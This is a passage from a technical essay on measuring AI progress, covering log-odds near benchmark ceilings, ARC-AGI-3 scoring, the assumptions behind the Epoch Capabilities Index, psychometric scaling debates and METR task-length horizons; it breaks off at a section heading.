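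Krakauer's fitted ceiling for MMLU is 94%. The curve would look the same whether 6% of the answer keys were wrong and the models were close to perfect on everything else, or all the keys were right and progress had stalled.

Dividing every score by 0.95 would correct for the faulty keys on average, but not precisely enough to help. On 1,000 questions, a score of 94.9% has a standard error of 0.7 points, almost as large as the gap between the two models. Having experts recheck the questions that the best models get "wrong" works better, though this misses any question where a model's answer matches a faulty key. A model can score above 95% on such a test by reproducing the key's mistakes, for instance if the answers leaked into its training text.

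Sampling error grows at the ends of the scale too. For n questions and accuracy p, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 200 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.14 at 50% accuracy and 0.5 at 98%. In percentage points, the standard error falls from 3.5 to 1.0, but the log-odds scale stretches each point near the ceiling by more than enough to offset this. A model at 98% has made four mistakes. Two fewer would raise its log-odds from 3.9 to 4.6, whereas two more right answers at 50% would add only 0.04. Matching the log-odds precision that 200 questions give at 50% would take about 2,550 questions at 98% and about 50,000 at 99.9%.

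Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to the counts. The log-odds of a perfect score then depend only on the length of the test, and are 6.0 for 200 questions and 7.6 for 1,000.

### Gaps that close on one scale and grow on another

The ceiling also distorts comparisons between groups of models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers on a small fixed budget will catch up with the frontier. Both groups benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, but frontier developers also spend more each year. Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows exponentially for both groups, but faster for the frontier.

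Their derivation starts from the exact-match formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, with effective compute C in place of model size. For answers of T tokens, and with positive constants A and α, it reads

accuracy = exp(−AT × C^(−α))

Plotted against log C, this is a Gompertz curve. When accuracy is high, the error rate is close to AT × C^(−α), and so

log(1/error) ≈ α log C − log(AT)

If error falls as a power of compute C, with exponent −α, then log(1/error) is a straight line in log C with slope α. If the frontier's compute grows by a factor of b each year and another group's by a smaller factor a, the gap in log(1/error) after t years is about αt × log(b/a), which grows without limit. The gap in accuracy eventually shrinks toward zero because both groups approach 100%.

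Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure that rises smoothly with compute and has an upper bound. On a measure without an upper bound, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), given some conditions on the shape of the curve.

The table works through an example with an invented starting accuracy of 13.5%. It uses estimates that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, which makes α about 0.154, and that hardware efficiency grows by a factor of 1.36 a year, algorithmic efficiency by 2.8 and frontier spending by 3.

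| Year | Fixed-budget accuracy | Frontier accuracy | Gap in points | Gap in log(1/error) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 49.0% | 73.6% | 24.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 77.5% | 95.4% | 17.9 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 96.8% | 99.9% | 3.1 | 3.4 | 29 |
| 30 | 99.6% | 99.997% | 0.4 | 5.1 | 160 |

By year 30, the groups are less than half a percentage point apart in accuracy, but the fixed-budget models make 160 times as many mistakes. The accuracy gap takes years to start closing, so someone with only the first five years of data would conclude that the frontier was pulling away on both scales.

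Fogelson's team argue that which scale to choose depends on how the model is used. They imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so for this engineer cheaper models eventually become nearly as good as the best. The other wants an agent to work for as long as possible without help, and keeps benefiting from advances in the best models. In chess, a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a stronger program would not win more often against people, though it may still beat other programs.

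The divergence is permanent only if the error rate falls all the way to zero. Suppose a loss of 0.001 per token remains no matter how much compute developers use. With ten-token answers, the error rate then never falls below 1%, log(1/error) never exceeds 4.6, and the gap closes on that scale as well. Fogelson and colleagues assume that this remaining loss is negligible, which is reasonable for questions with a single clear answer but less so for tasks with ambiguous instructions. On a real benchmark where 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the two groups would appear to converge on either scale.

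The assumption that mistakes are independent is another weak point, as it was in the original formula. The model also assumes that new algorithms reach everyone, but companies keep some of theirs secret. The assumption that compute grows exponentially matters less. Fogelson and colleagues show that if the gap on a given measure closes under exponential growth, it also closes when compute grows as a power of time, though more slowly.

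### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near the floor to 79% in eight months. The benchmark is a set of turn-based games on a coloured grid, and the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives scores of 0.1% to 0.5% for four leading models at the benchmark's release in March. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

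These percentages are not shares of games won. Each level that a model finishes earns

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

where the human figure is the median among first-time players who finished the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions. A model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought 50% too generous for a model that needs twice as many actions as a person.

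Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, and a model can't score more than the total weight of the levels it has finished. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Both rules can make steady improvement look like acceleration. If three successive models finish every level with four times, twice and exactly the human number of actions, they score 6%, 25% and 100%. Without squaring, they would score 25%, 50% and 100%, and on a logarithmic scale of actions the two improvements would be the same size. If five successive models match the human number of actions but finish one, two, three, four and all five levels, they score 7%, 20%, 40%, 67% and 100%. The rules also compound, so a model that finishes the first two of five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 5%.

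However, the squaring can't explain most of the actual rise. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes scores at least 4%. If this limit applied to the launch runs, the best model, which scored 0.5%, finished at most an eighth of the levels by weight and would have scored at most 2.5% without squaring. To score 79%, a model must finish at least 79% of the levels by weight.

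Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally needed about as many actions as a person, so squaring makes little difference to its scores on those levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

The formula leaves more doubt about the gap between two models released in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Without squaring, the first score could be anywhere from about 8% to 28% and the second from about 30% to 55%, depending on whether each model finished a few levels efficiently or many levels inefficiently. The gap could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 47 percentage points.

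Near the floor, scores depend on a handful of easy levels. ARC Prize tests leading models on a set of 55 games. In a set of that size with five levels per game, finishing one opening level at human efficiency adds 0.12 points. The fivefold difference between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch therefore equals about three opening levels. The designers made opening levels so easy that random play occasionally finishes one.

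Changing the human baseline changes the whole scale. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes an April 2026 switch in the baseline from the second-best player to the median player. If the median player needs 40% more actions than the second-best, the switch nearly doubles a model's score on any level below the cap, because the score squares the ratio of human to model actions. Together with a higher cap on level scores, the switch added only about half a point to the results, but models were scoring close to zero at the time.

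The set-up around the model affects scores even more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its private reasoning between actions and summarize old material instead of losing it. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a similar set-up. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6's 7.8% and GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column, so a curve drawn through that column mixes a change of model with a change of set-up.

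With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard set-up. At its maximum reasoning effort, it needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A model that needed half as many actions as Astra would score almost no higher, because ARC Prize caps level scores at 115% and game scores at 100%. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the level cap, which would allow 132%.)

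The top of the scale is also well above the average person. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed to finish it, and those people score zero on that level.

Log-odds would not fix this scale, because a score of 79% doesn't mean 79 successes for every 21 failures, and so its odds have no natural interpretation. Two separate curves would be easier to interpret, one for the share of levels finished and one for the number of actions per finished level relative to people. The first would still have a ceiling at 100%, but the second could keep falling after models had finished every game.

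## Capability indices and the assumed curve behind their units

A single benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range of capability. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score about 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. A capability index combines many benchmarks, both easy and hard, into one score for each model. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

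ECI has no maximum, so ECI scores don't have to flatten the way percentages do. But Epoch AI has to assume a curve to convert percentages into ECI points, and the choice of curve determines how many points each rise in percentage adds.

### From percentages to one number

The formula for the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's discrimination (how steeply scores rise with capability) and σ is the logistic curve. The curve that connects C − D to a score is the link function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

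Take a benchmark with D = 0 and α = 1, and three models that score 27%, 50% and 88%. Solving the formula for C gives

C = ln(score / (1 − score))

which is −1, 0 and +2. The third model is therefore two units above the second, and the second is one unit above the first. With only one benchmark, the index is just the log-odds of the score.

A second benchmark extends the scale. Suppose it also has α = 1, and the model at +2 scores 50% on it, so the benchmark's difficulty is 2. A new model that scores 73% on this benchmark must be at +3. The formula then predicts that the new model would score 95% on the first benchmark, even if nobody has tested it there.

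Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Rosetta Stone estimated everything together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. It used no information about release dates or training compute.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI is a set of grid puzzles.

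| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, but WeirdML covers a much wider range.

### Why the absolute values mean nothing

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary and have to be set by convention.

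The Rosetta Stone paper gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Rescaling the paper's scores to match those two values puts GPT-4 at 125.

GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the first scale and 1.2 times on the second, so neither ratio is meaningful. But on both scales, the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four times the gap from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.84 against 0.21 on the first, and 20 against 5 on the second). Interval scales preserve such comparisons of gaps, and these are interval scales if the logistic curve is right.

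### The Bayesian revision

The original fit produced one best value for each model. Álvarez and Barry (2026) replaced it with a Bayesian fit in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, which Epoch AI published on 4 November 2026. The new fit estimates how plausible each combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes is, given the scores. A model's ECI is now the mean of its plausible values, and comes with a 90% interval.

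The new method also has an explicit account of noise. Actual scores scatter around the expected score p with a standard deviation of 2s√(p(1 − p)), where s differs between benchmarks, so the scatter is widest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Dividing this by the steepness of the logistic curve at that point, αp(1 − p), gives the approximate uncertainty in capability from a single score:

2s / (α√(p(1 − p)))

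With s = 0.1 and ARC-AGI's slope, the uncertainty is 1.9 points for a score of 50% and 4.4 points for a score of 95%. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes a similar calculation for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but assumes the same noise at every score. A score of 50% then implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The uncertainty grows about fivefold instead of 2.3-fold because of this different assumption.

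The distribution that Epoch AI uses for the noise can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so it records these scores as 0.1% and 99.9%. The cutoff is arbitrary, and Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it affects the results. Under the index's formulas, for a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and s = 0.1, recording a perfect score as 99.99% instead of 99.9% raises the capability that best fits it from about 21 to about 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Other benchmarks will usually dilute the effect, but a frontier model may have perfect or nearly perfect scores on several. However, Epoch AI requires every model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

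The two anchor models' scores have no uncertainty because Epoch AI rescales every plausible solution to put them at 130 and 150. Any uncertainty about the distance between them therefore widens the other models' intervals. The intervals don't reflect uncertainty about whether the logistic curve is right, since every solution uses it.

### The case for a linear scale

Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. For example, when the index launched, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete. Epoch AI also says that the slope of an ECI trend means nothing by itself, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

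In the formula, linearity means that a given gain in points multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor from any starting score, whether 100 or 140. Ten more points multiply the odds by e^2.1, or about 8, on ARC-AGI and by e^0.8, or about 2.2, on WeirdML.

The Rosetta Stone paper makes the simpler assumption that a benchmark score rises in proportion to capability until the benchmark becomes too easy, and it uses a logistic curve to smooth the corners. On the resulting scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although the fit did not use compute data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't single out one scale. If capability C is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, then e^C is a power of compute, which is just as simple a law.

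If equal steps on the index are supposed to be equally impressive, they can be compared with people's impressions. In a fit that included older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet many people were less impressed by the second step. The researchers suggest that the releases in between may have made GPT-5 seem less impressive, and that the estimates for early models are unreliable because the data are sparse. Either explanation could be true, but the index doesn't match people's impressions in this case.

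### Other curves that fit

Lewis objects that the link function alone sets the intervals, and compares ECI to IQ. The step from an IQ of 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because psychologists assign scores to fit a bell curve. With ECI, a rise from 27% to 50% counts for half as much as a rise from 50% to 88% because Epoch AI chose the logistic curve.

The table applies other curves to the same three scores, including the lopsided Gompertz curve and its mirror image.

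| Assumed curve | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Second gap ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Cumulative bell curve | 0.61 | 1.18 | 1.9 |
| Clipped straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Gompertz | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| Mirrored Gompertz | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |

All five curves fit the three scores perfectly, since data from a single benchmark can't rule out any of them. The curves differ moderately in how large they make a gain in this range, and far more near the ceiling. A rise from 98% to 99.9% is three times as large as the rise from 27% to 50% on the logistic curve, but a twelfth as large on the clipped line.

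With many overlapping benchmarks, some curves should fit the scores better than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared the logistic curve with the clipped line, which rises evenly from 0% to 100% and is flat elsewhere. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%. The Akaike criterion favoured the logistic curve by 18 points, normally a clear margin, but that comparison wrongly treats the scores as independent and equally noisy. The researchers concluded that the two fit about equally well.

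Lewis considers the choice among common curves a fairly minor problem, because any sensible one would give much the same broad picture. To show this, Lewis replaces every model's ECI with its rank, which discards the size of the gaps between models, and finds that ranks and ECI scores still correlate at about 0.97.

That correlation is less reassuring than it sounds for anyone who cares about the shape of the curve. Suppose that 200 models have ranks from 1 to 200 and that their capability grows with the square of their rank. The correlation between rank and capability is still 0.97, yet the top tenth of the ranks covers 19 times as much capability as the bottom tenth. A high correlation shows that two scales agree about which models are far apart. It can't show whether progress is steady or accelerating. (Rank would make a poor progress measure anyway, because a developer could speed up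 "progress" by splitting one release into a hundred small ones.)

### One curve for every benchmark

Lewis's more serious objection is to an assumption that all the fits above share. Whatever the curve's shape, it must be the same for every benchmark, apart from a shift for difficulty and a stretch for slope.

For a whole benchmark, the curve depends heavily on which questions its designers picked. The Rosetta Stone paper notes that the slope reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty. The curve's shape reflects how the difficulties are distributed within that range. Using a logistic curve for every benchmark therefore assumes that question difficulties follow the same bell-like distribution in dozens of benchmarks, covering chess, coding, physics and other subjects. Adding a batch of easy questions to just one of them would break that assumption.

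Without this assumption, the units disappear. Let f be any strictly increasing function, and give each model a new capability C* = f(C). If benchmark b had the curve F_b(C), give it the new curve

F_b*(C*) = F_b(f⁻¹(C*))

Every predicted score is the same as before, and every new curve still rises with capability, so no set of scores, however large, could distinguish C from C*. If we assume only that each item's success rate never falls as ability rises, we get Mokken scaling, which can put models in order but determines capability only up to a monotone transformation. A steady rise on one scale could then be a speed-up or a slowdown on another, as with the five models at the start.

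A commenter on the essay asked how the link function could be a minor matter when everything relies on it. Lewis answered that changing the curve for all benchmarks together is a separate question from letting each benchmark have its own curve. Lewis compared the first to using rulers with uneven tick marks, which still measure long distances about right when several are laid end to end. The second is like using rulers of unknown and different lengths.

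The reader also asked what evidence would count, and suggested refitting the index with other common curves to see whether trends such as the apparent speed-up since 2024 survive. Lewis expected them to survive, so would not treat this as strong support for the scale, though a trend's disappearance would be strong evidence against it. Lewis doubted the shared shape partly on intuition and partly because some of Epoch AI's plots of benchmark scores against ECI look more S-shaped than others. The data are too sparse and noisy to judge much more by eye.

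### What the Rasch model buys

The other way to get firm units is to assume more. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in 1960 in which every question has the same slope:

log-odds of success = C − D

In the Rasch model, one more unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer to every question. The difference in ability between two test-takers is therefore the same whichever questions are used to compare them, a property Rasch called specific objectivity. The Bradley–Terry model rates chess players in the same units, with an opponent in place of the question.

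ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about eight on ARC-AGI but by little more than two on WeirdML, so the same gain in ECI doesn't always mean the same change in odds. Which benchmark is harder also depends on the model's ECI. At ECI 140, the scores are 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, but at 150 they are 72% and 59%. Under the Rasch model, the curves never cross, so a harder question is harder for everyone.

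The drawback of the Rasch model is that real benchmarks don't fit it. To build a Rasch version of ECI, someone would have to find enough benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, from very easy to very hard, and throw out the rest. Some psychometricians defend this kind of selection because they think questions that don't fit the model are bad instruments. Others think people should choose the questions they want on a test and then find a model that describes it.

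Lewis adds that even if this succeeded, equal steps on a Rasch scale of mathematics benchmarks would be equal in the log-odds of answering mathematics questions correctly, and these need not be equal steps in mathematical ability. Chess ratings avoid this problem only because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning.

What the scale measures also depends on the mix of benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone paper points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would stay the same. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes Anthropic's own published version of the index, which is fitted with some of its internal benchmarks and may not match the public one.

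A single number can even rank test-takers in the wrong order. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can produce both rankings. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The four-ability model predicts held-out scores much better than a single index. But the table of scores was only 6% full, and the fit settled on one set of axes only after the researchers added assumptions about which groups of people and which models should outperform others. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

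The four-axis fit also starts each curve at the score expected from guessing, but like ECI it has no ceilings below 100%. If errors in the answer key limit a perfect model to 95% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the logistic formula converts that score to a capability 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable the model is. This lowers the best models' estimates.

### The precedent from school tests

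Psychometricians have argued about the same problem for decades. Frederic Lord, who developed much of item response theory (the family of models that includes ECI's formula), addressed it in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1975). On the usual scale, harder questions tended to have steeper curves. Lord found a transformation of the scale that removed this correlation. If the questions' curves are transformed to match, the new scale fits pupils' answers exactly as well as the old one, so the answers can't be used to choose between the two scales.

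According to Lewis, ECI shows a similar pattern, in which discrimination tends to rise with difficulty. Stretching the top of the scale would make the steep curves there shallower and could remove the pattern. It would also make recent gains look larger.

The closest parallel to ECI is vertical scaling, which puts school tests for different grades on one scale. Eight-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds can't usefully take the same test, so testing companies give neighbouring grades some questions in common and link the tests in a chain, much as ECI links older benchmarks to FrontierMath. In *The Choice of Scale for Educational Measurement* (1986), Wendy Yen discussed how the scaling method affects the results. Louis Thurstone's older method, which assumes that ability follows a bell curve within each grade, tended to produce scales on which pupils' scores spread out with age, whereas scales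 from item response models could show the scores drawing together. Whether weak pupils appeared to fall further behind therefore depended on the method, and Yen did not think the data could settle which scale was the true one.

The reading-score gaps in Bond and Lang's study, whose 2013 version is subtitled *The Fragility of Results*, were just as sensitive to the choice of scale. The survey's tests had already been scored with an item response model, so using that kind of model did not keep the trend from depending on the scale.

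Unlike school testers, AI researchers can test a model repeatedly from the same starting state without tiring it, but they have much less data. Lewis contrasts ECI's roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models with human tests that may draw on hundreds of questions, each tried out on thousands of people. Epoch AI calls its work on joining benchmarks "just an early attempt".

### Can the data establish equal steps?

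The psychologist Joel Michell has pressed the most radical version of the criticism since the 1990s. He argues that psychometricians usually assume that an attribute such as intelligence is quantitative, so that one difference can be twice another, when they should test this as an empirical hypothesis. A good fit to a logistic curve doesn't test it, because using the curve already means assuming that the attribute is quantitative.

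Michell also noticed that the Rasch model gets its equal units from the randomness in people's answers. Without that randomness, everyone would pass all the questions below their ability and fail all the ones above it, and the answers would reveal only an order. Oddly, then, a more precise test would have less information about the units.

Psychometricians have a good reply to the charge that equal steps are always a mere assumption. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964) that a table of ordered results can establish them under conditions that one can check. Suppose that an easy benchmark and a hard one have the same curve and the same slope, but that nobody knows what the curve looks like. Three models get these scores:

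| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | |
| Model 2 | 70% | 40% |
| Model 3 | | 70% |

Equal scores mean equal values of C − D. Model 1's score on the easy benchmark matches Model 2's on the hard one, so Model 2 is ahead of Model 1 by the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks. Model 2's score on the easy benchmark matches Model 3's on the hard one, so Model 3 is ahead of Model 2 by the same amount. This holds whether or not the curve is logistic.

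A third, still harder benchmark could also test the conclusion. If Model 3 scores 40% on it, Model 2 should get the same score on it as Model 1 gets on the hard benchmark. If Model 2 doesn't, the three benchmarks can't share one scale with one curve and one slope. Defenders of the Rasch model regard it as a version of this kind of measurement that allows for chance, and on that view its intervals are as legitimate as many in physics.

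Luce and Tukey's argument answers the complaint about the logistic curve better than the complaint about the shared shape, because it also requires the benchmarks to have one curve in common. But it makes that assumption testable, which critics of psychometrics who follow Michell often don't acknowledge. ECI's benchmarks would fail the simplest version of the test because their slopes differ, and most of the table of scores is empty, which leaves few chances to try a more flexible version.

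There is also a practical defence, which is that scientists can always rescale a quantity and prefer scales on which many laws are simple. Lewis accepts that temperature measurement developed this way. Steps that were equal on a mercury thermometer were slightly unequal on an alcohol one, and physicists improved both the instruments and the theory until they had a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid. Lewis is less hopeful about AI, where the differences between rival measures are much larger and there are few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is more sceptical still, and suggests that aggregation is an attempt to get more signal out of benchmarks than they contain.

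An example gives a sense of how strange the benchmarks' curves would have to be for ECI to mislead. Suppose that a point at 150 represents twice as much improvement as a point at 130, and that the value of a point grows smoothly, doubling every 20 points. If ECI rose steadily, the actual rate of progress would then double with every 20 points gained. A benchmark whose curve looks symmetrical in ECI would be lopsided on the corrected scale, with a longer stretch from 50% to 80% than from 20% to 50%. The upper stretch would be 1.26 times as long as the lower one for ARC-AGI, and 1.8 times as long for WeirdML.

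A 26% difference is hard to see in a few dozen noisy scores, so steep benchmarks like ARC-AGI are of little use for distinguishing a steady trend from a doubling one. The two trends look quite different on shallow benchmarks like WeirdML. But a lopsided curve is evidence about the scale only if the lopsidedness doesn't come from the benchmark's mix of questions, so a convincing test would need many independently built shallow benchmarks whose curves are all lopsided in the same direction.

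## Task length as a scale: hours or the logarithm of hours

Task length has a natural unit, unlike an ECI score. METR (2026), a research non-profit, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people need for the tasks rather than how long the model takes. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed 50% of the time.

On a chart marked in hours, the best models' time horizons stay near zero for years and then rise steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the same estimates form a nearly straight line.

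### How success rates become hours

METR has software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

This is ECI's formula, with log h, the logarithm of the horizon, as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The difficulties here come from timing people instead of from the AI scores. The slope α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

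Rewriting the formula in terms of odds shows what a doubling means:

P / (1 − P) = (h/t)^α

With α = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of success on a one-hour task, 2 to 1 odds on a half-hour task and 1 to 2 odds on a two-hour task. Doubling the horizon doubles the odds on tasks of every length. If all models share the same α, equal steps in log h are therefore equal steps in log-odds, as on a Rasch scale.

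The formula doesn't assume any trend over time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in the fit, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding. METR puts the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period since 2019. If the horizon doubles every D days, then after d days

h = h₀ × 2^(d/D), so log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + d/D

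Task length in hours, h, follows an exponential curve, and log₂ h follows a straight line. Doubling GPT-4's 3.5 minutes adds 3.5 minutes, and doubling GPT-5's 214 minutes adds more than three and a half hours, but both add 1 to log₂ h.

### Hours as a unit

Hours are a familiar ratio scale for task length. Most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in an afternoon, and employers often pay by the hour. For someone deciding which jobs to give a model, a rise from four to eight hours covers far more paid work than a rise from four to eight minutes.

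But ratios of human time need not match ratios of ability or economic value. A company whose model can handle one-hour jobs can often split a two-hour job in half, and then a model with twice the horizon is worth less than twice as much. The longer-horizon model could also be worth more than twice as much, if most of the cost was in checking and joining the pieces.

The number of hours also depends on whom METR timed. On some tasks from METR's own code, outside engineers took roughly ten times as long as METR's staff. If everyone had taken twice as long on every task, all the horizons would double, and the line in log-hours would move up by one unit without changing slope.

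ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this kind of error in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

An error that grows with task length would affect the slope too. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks. If it had, and recorded times rose only as the 0.8th power of the times an average engineer would need, each recorded doubling would represent 1.25 real doublings. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the published one.

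### The case for the logarithm

Log-hours track the simplest score, the share of tasks solved. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about 6 percentage points in that share. Someone who counts steady gains in that share as steady progress should therefore prefer log-hours.

This is weaker support than it looks, because the spacing of the tasks could produce it. The range from one second to 30 hours, roughly the length of the longest task in the suite, contains 16.7 doublings. If task lengths were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon would bring another 6% of the tasks within it. If they were spread evenly in hours instead, the score would be nearly proportional to the horizon in hours over much of the range.

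Human completion times provide a more independent argument. The times that different people take over the same task tend to follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A common model in psychology is

log(time) = difficulty − ability

so a slightly less able person takes longer by the same factor on every task. A repair that takes one mechanic twenty minutes may take another three hours, but few people would call the first nine times as able. On this view, the exponential curve is partly a fact about people, whose working time grows exponentially as tasks get harder, and AI ability could be rising in a straight line. One can reply that intuition may compress real differences, as hearing does with loudness, and that time is the better measure of ability after all.

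Nguyen and Fithian checked whether difficulty for AI models also rises in line with log-hours. Using results from 26 models on 228 tasks, they replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates for different task lengths. Difficulty rose roughly in line with log t over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

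Their flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line did. They also plotted ability without converting it to time, and once they had matched the zero and the unit, the result was almost identical to METR's log-horizons (R² = 0.996). Log-hours are therefore close to an interval scale in log-odds for these tasks, except in the flat stretch. This may not hold beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off again for longer tasks, horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability.

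### One version step against all earlier progress

METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to hours, the 426-minute gain between these two versions was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. This also holds with the 320 minutes that METR reported for Opus 4.5 in January 2026.

In log-hours, the same step was 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. A gain of 1.3 doublings is large for two and a half months, but most people who have used these models would find it easier to believe than the gain measured in hours.

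On any exponential curve, each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined, so Opus 4.6 is not a special case. Anyone who treats hours as a measure of capability must conclude, once every doubling time, that capability has just grown as much as in all the time before. They can accept this for the amount of work models can take on, but it is much harder to accept for intelligence or skill.

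The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, because few tasks were still hard enough to test the model. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The step up from the previous version would be 25 minutes at the bottom of that interval and about 61 hours at the top.

### A constant failure rate

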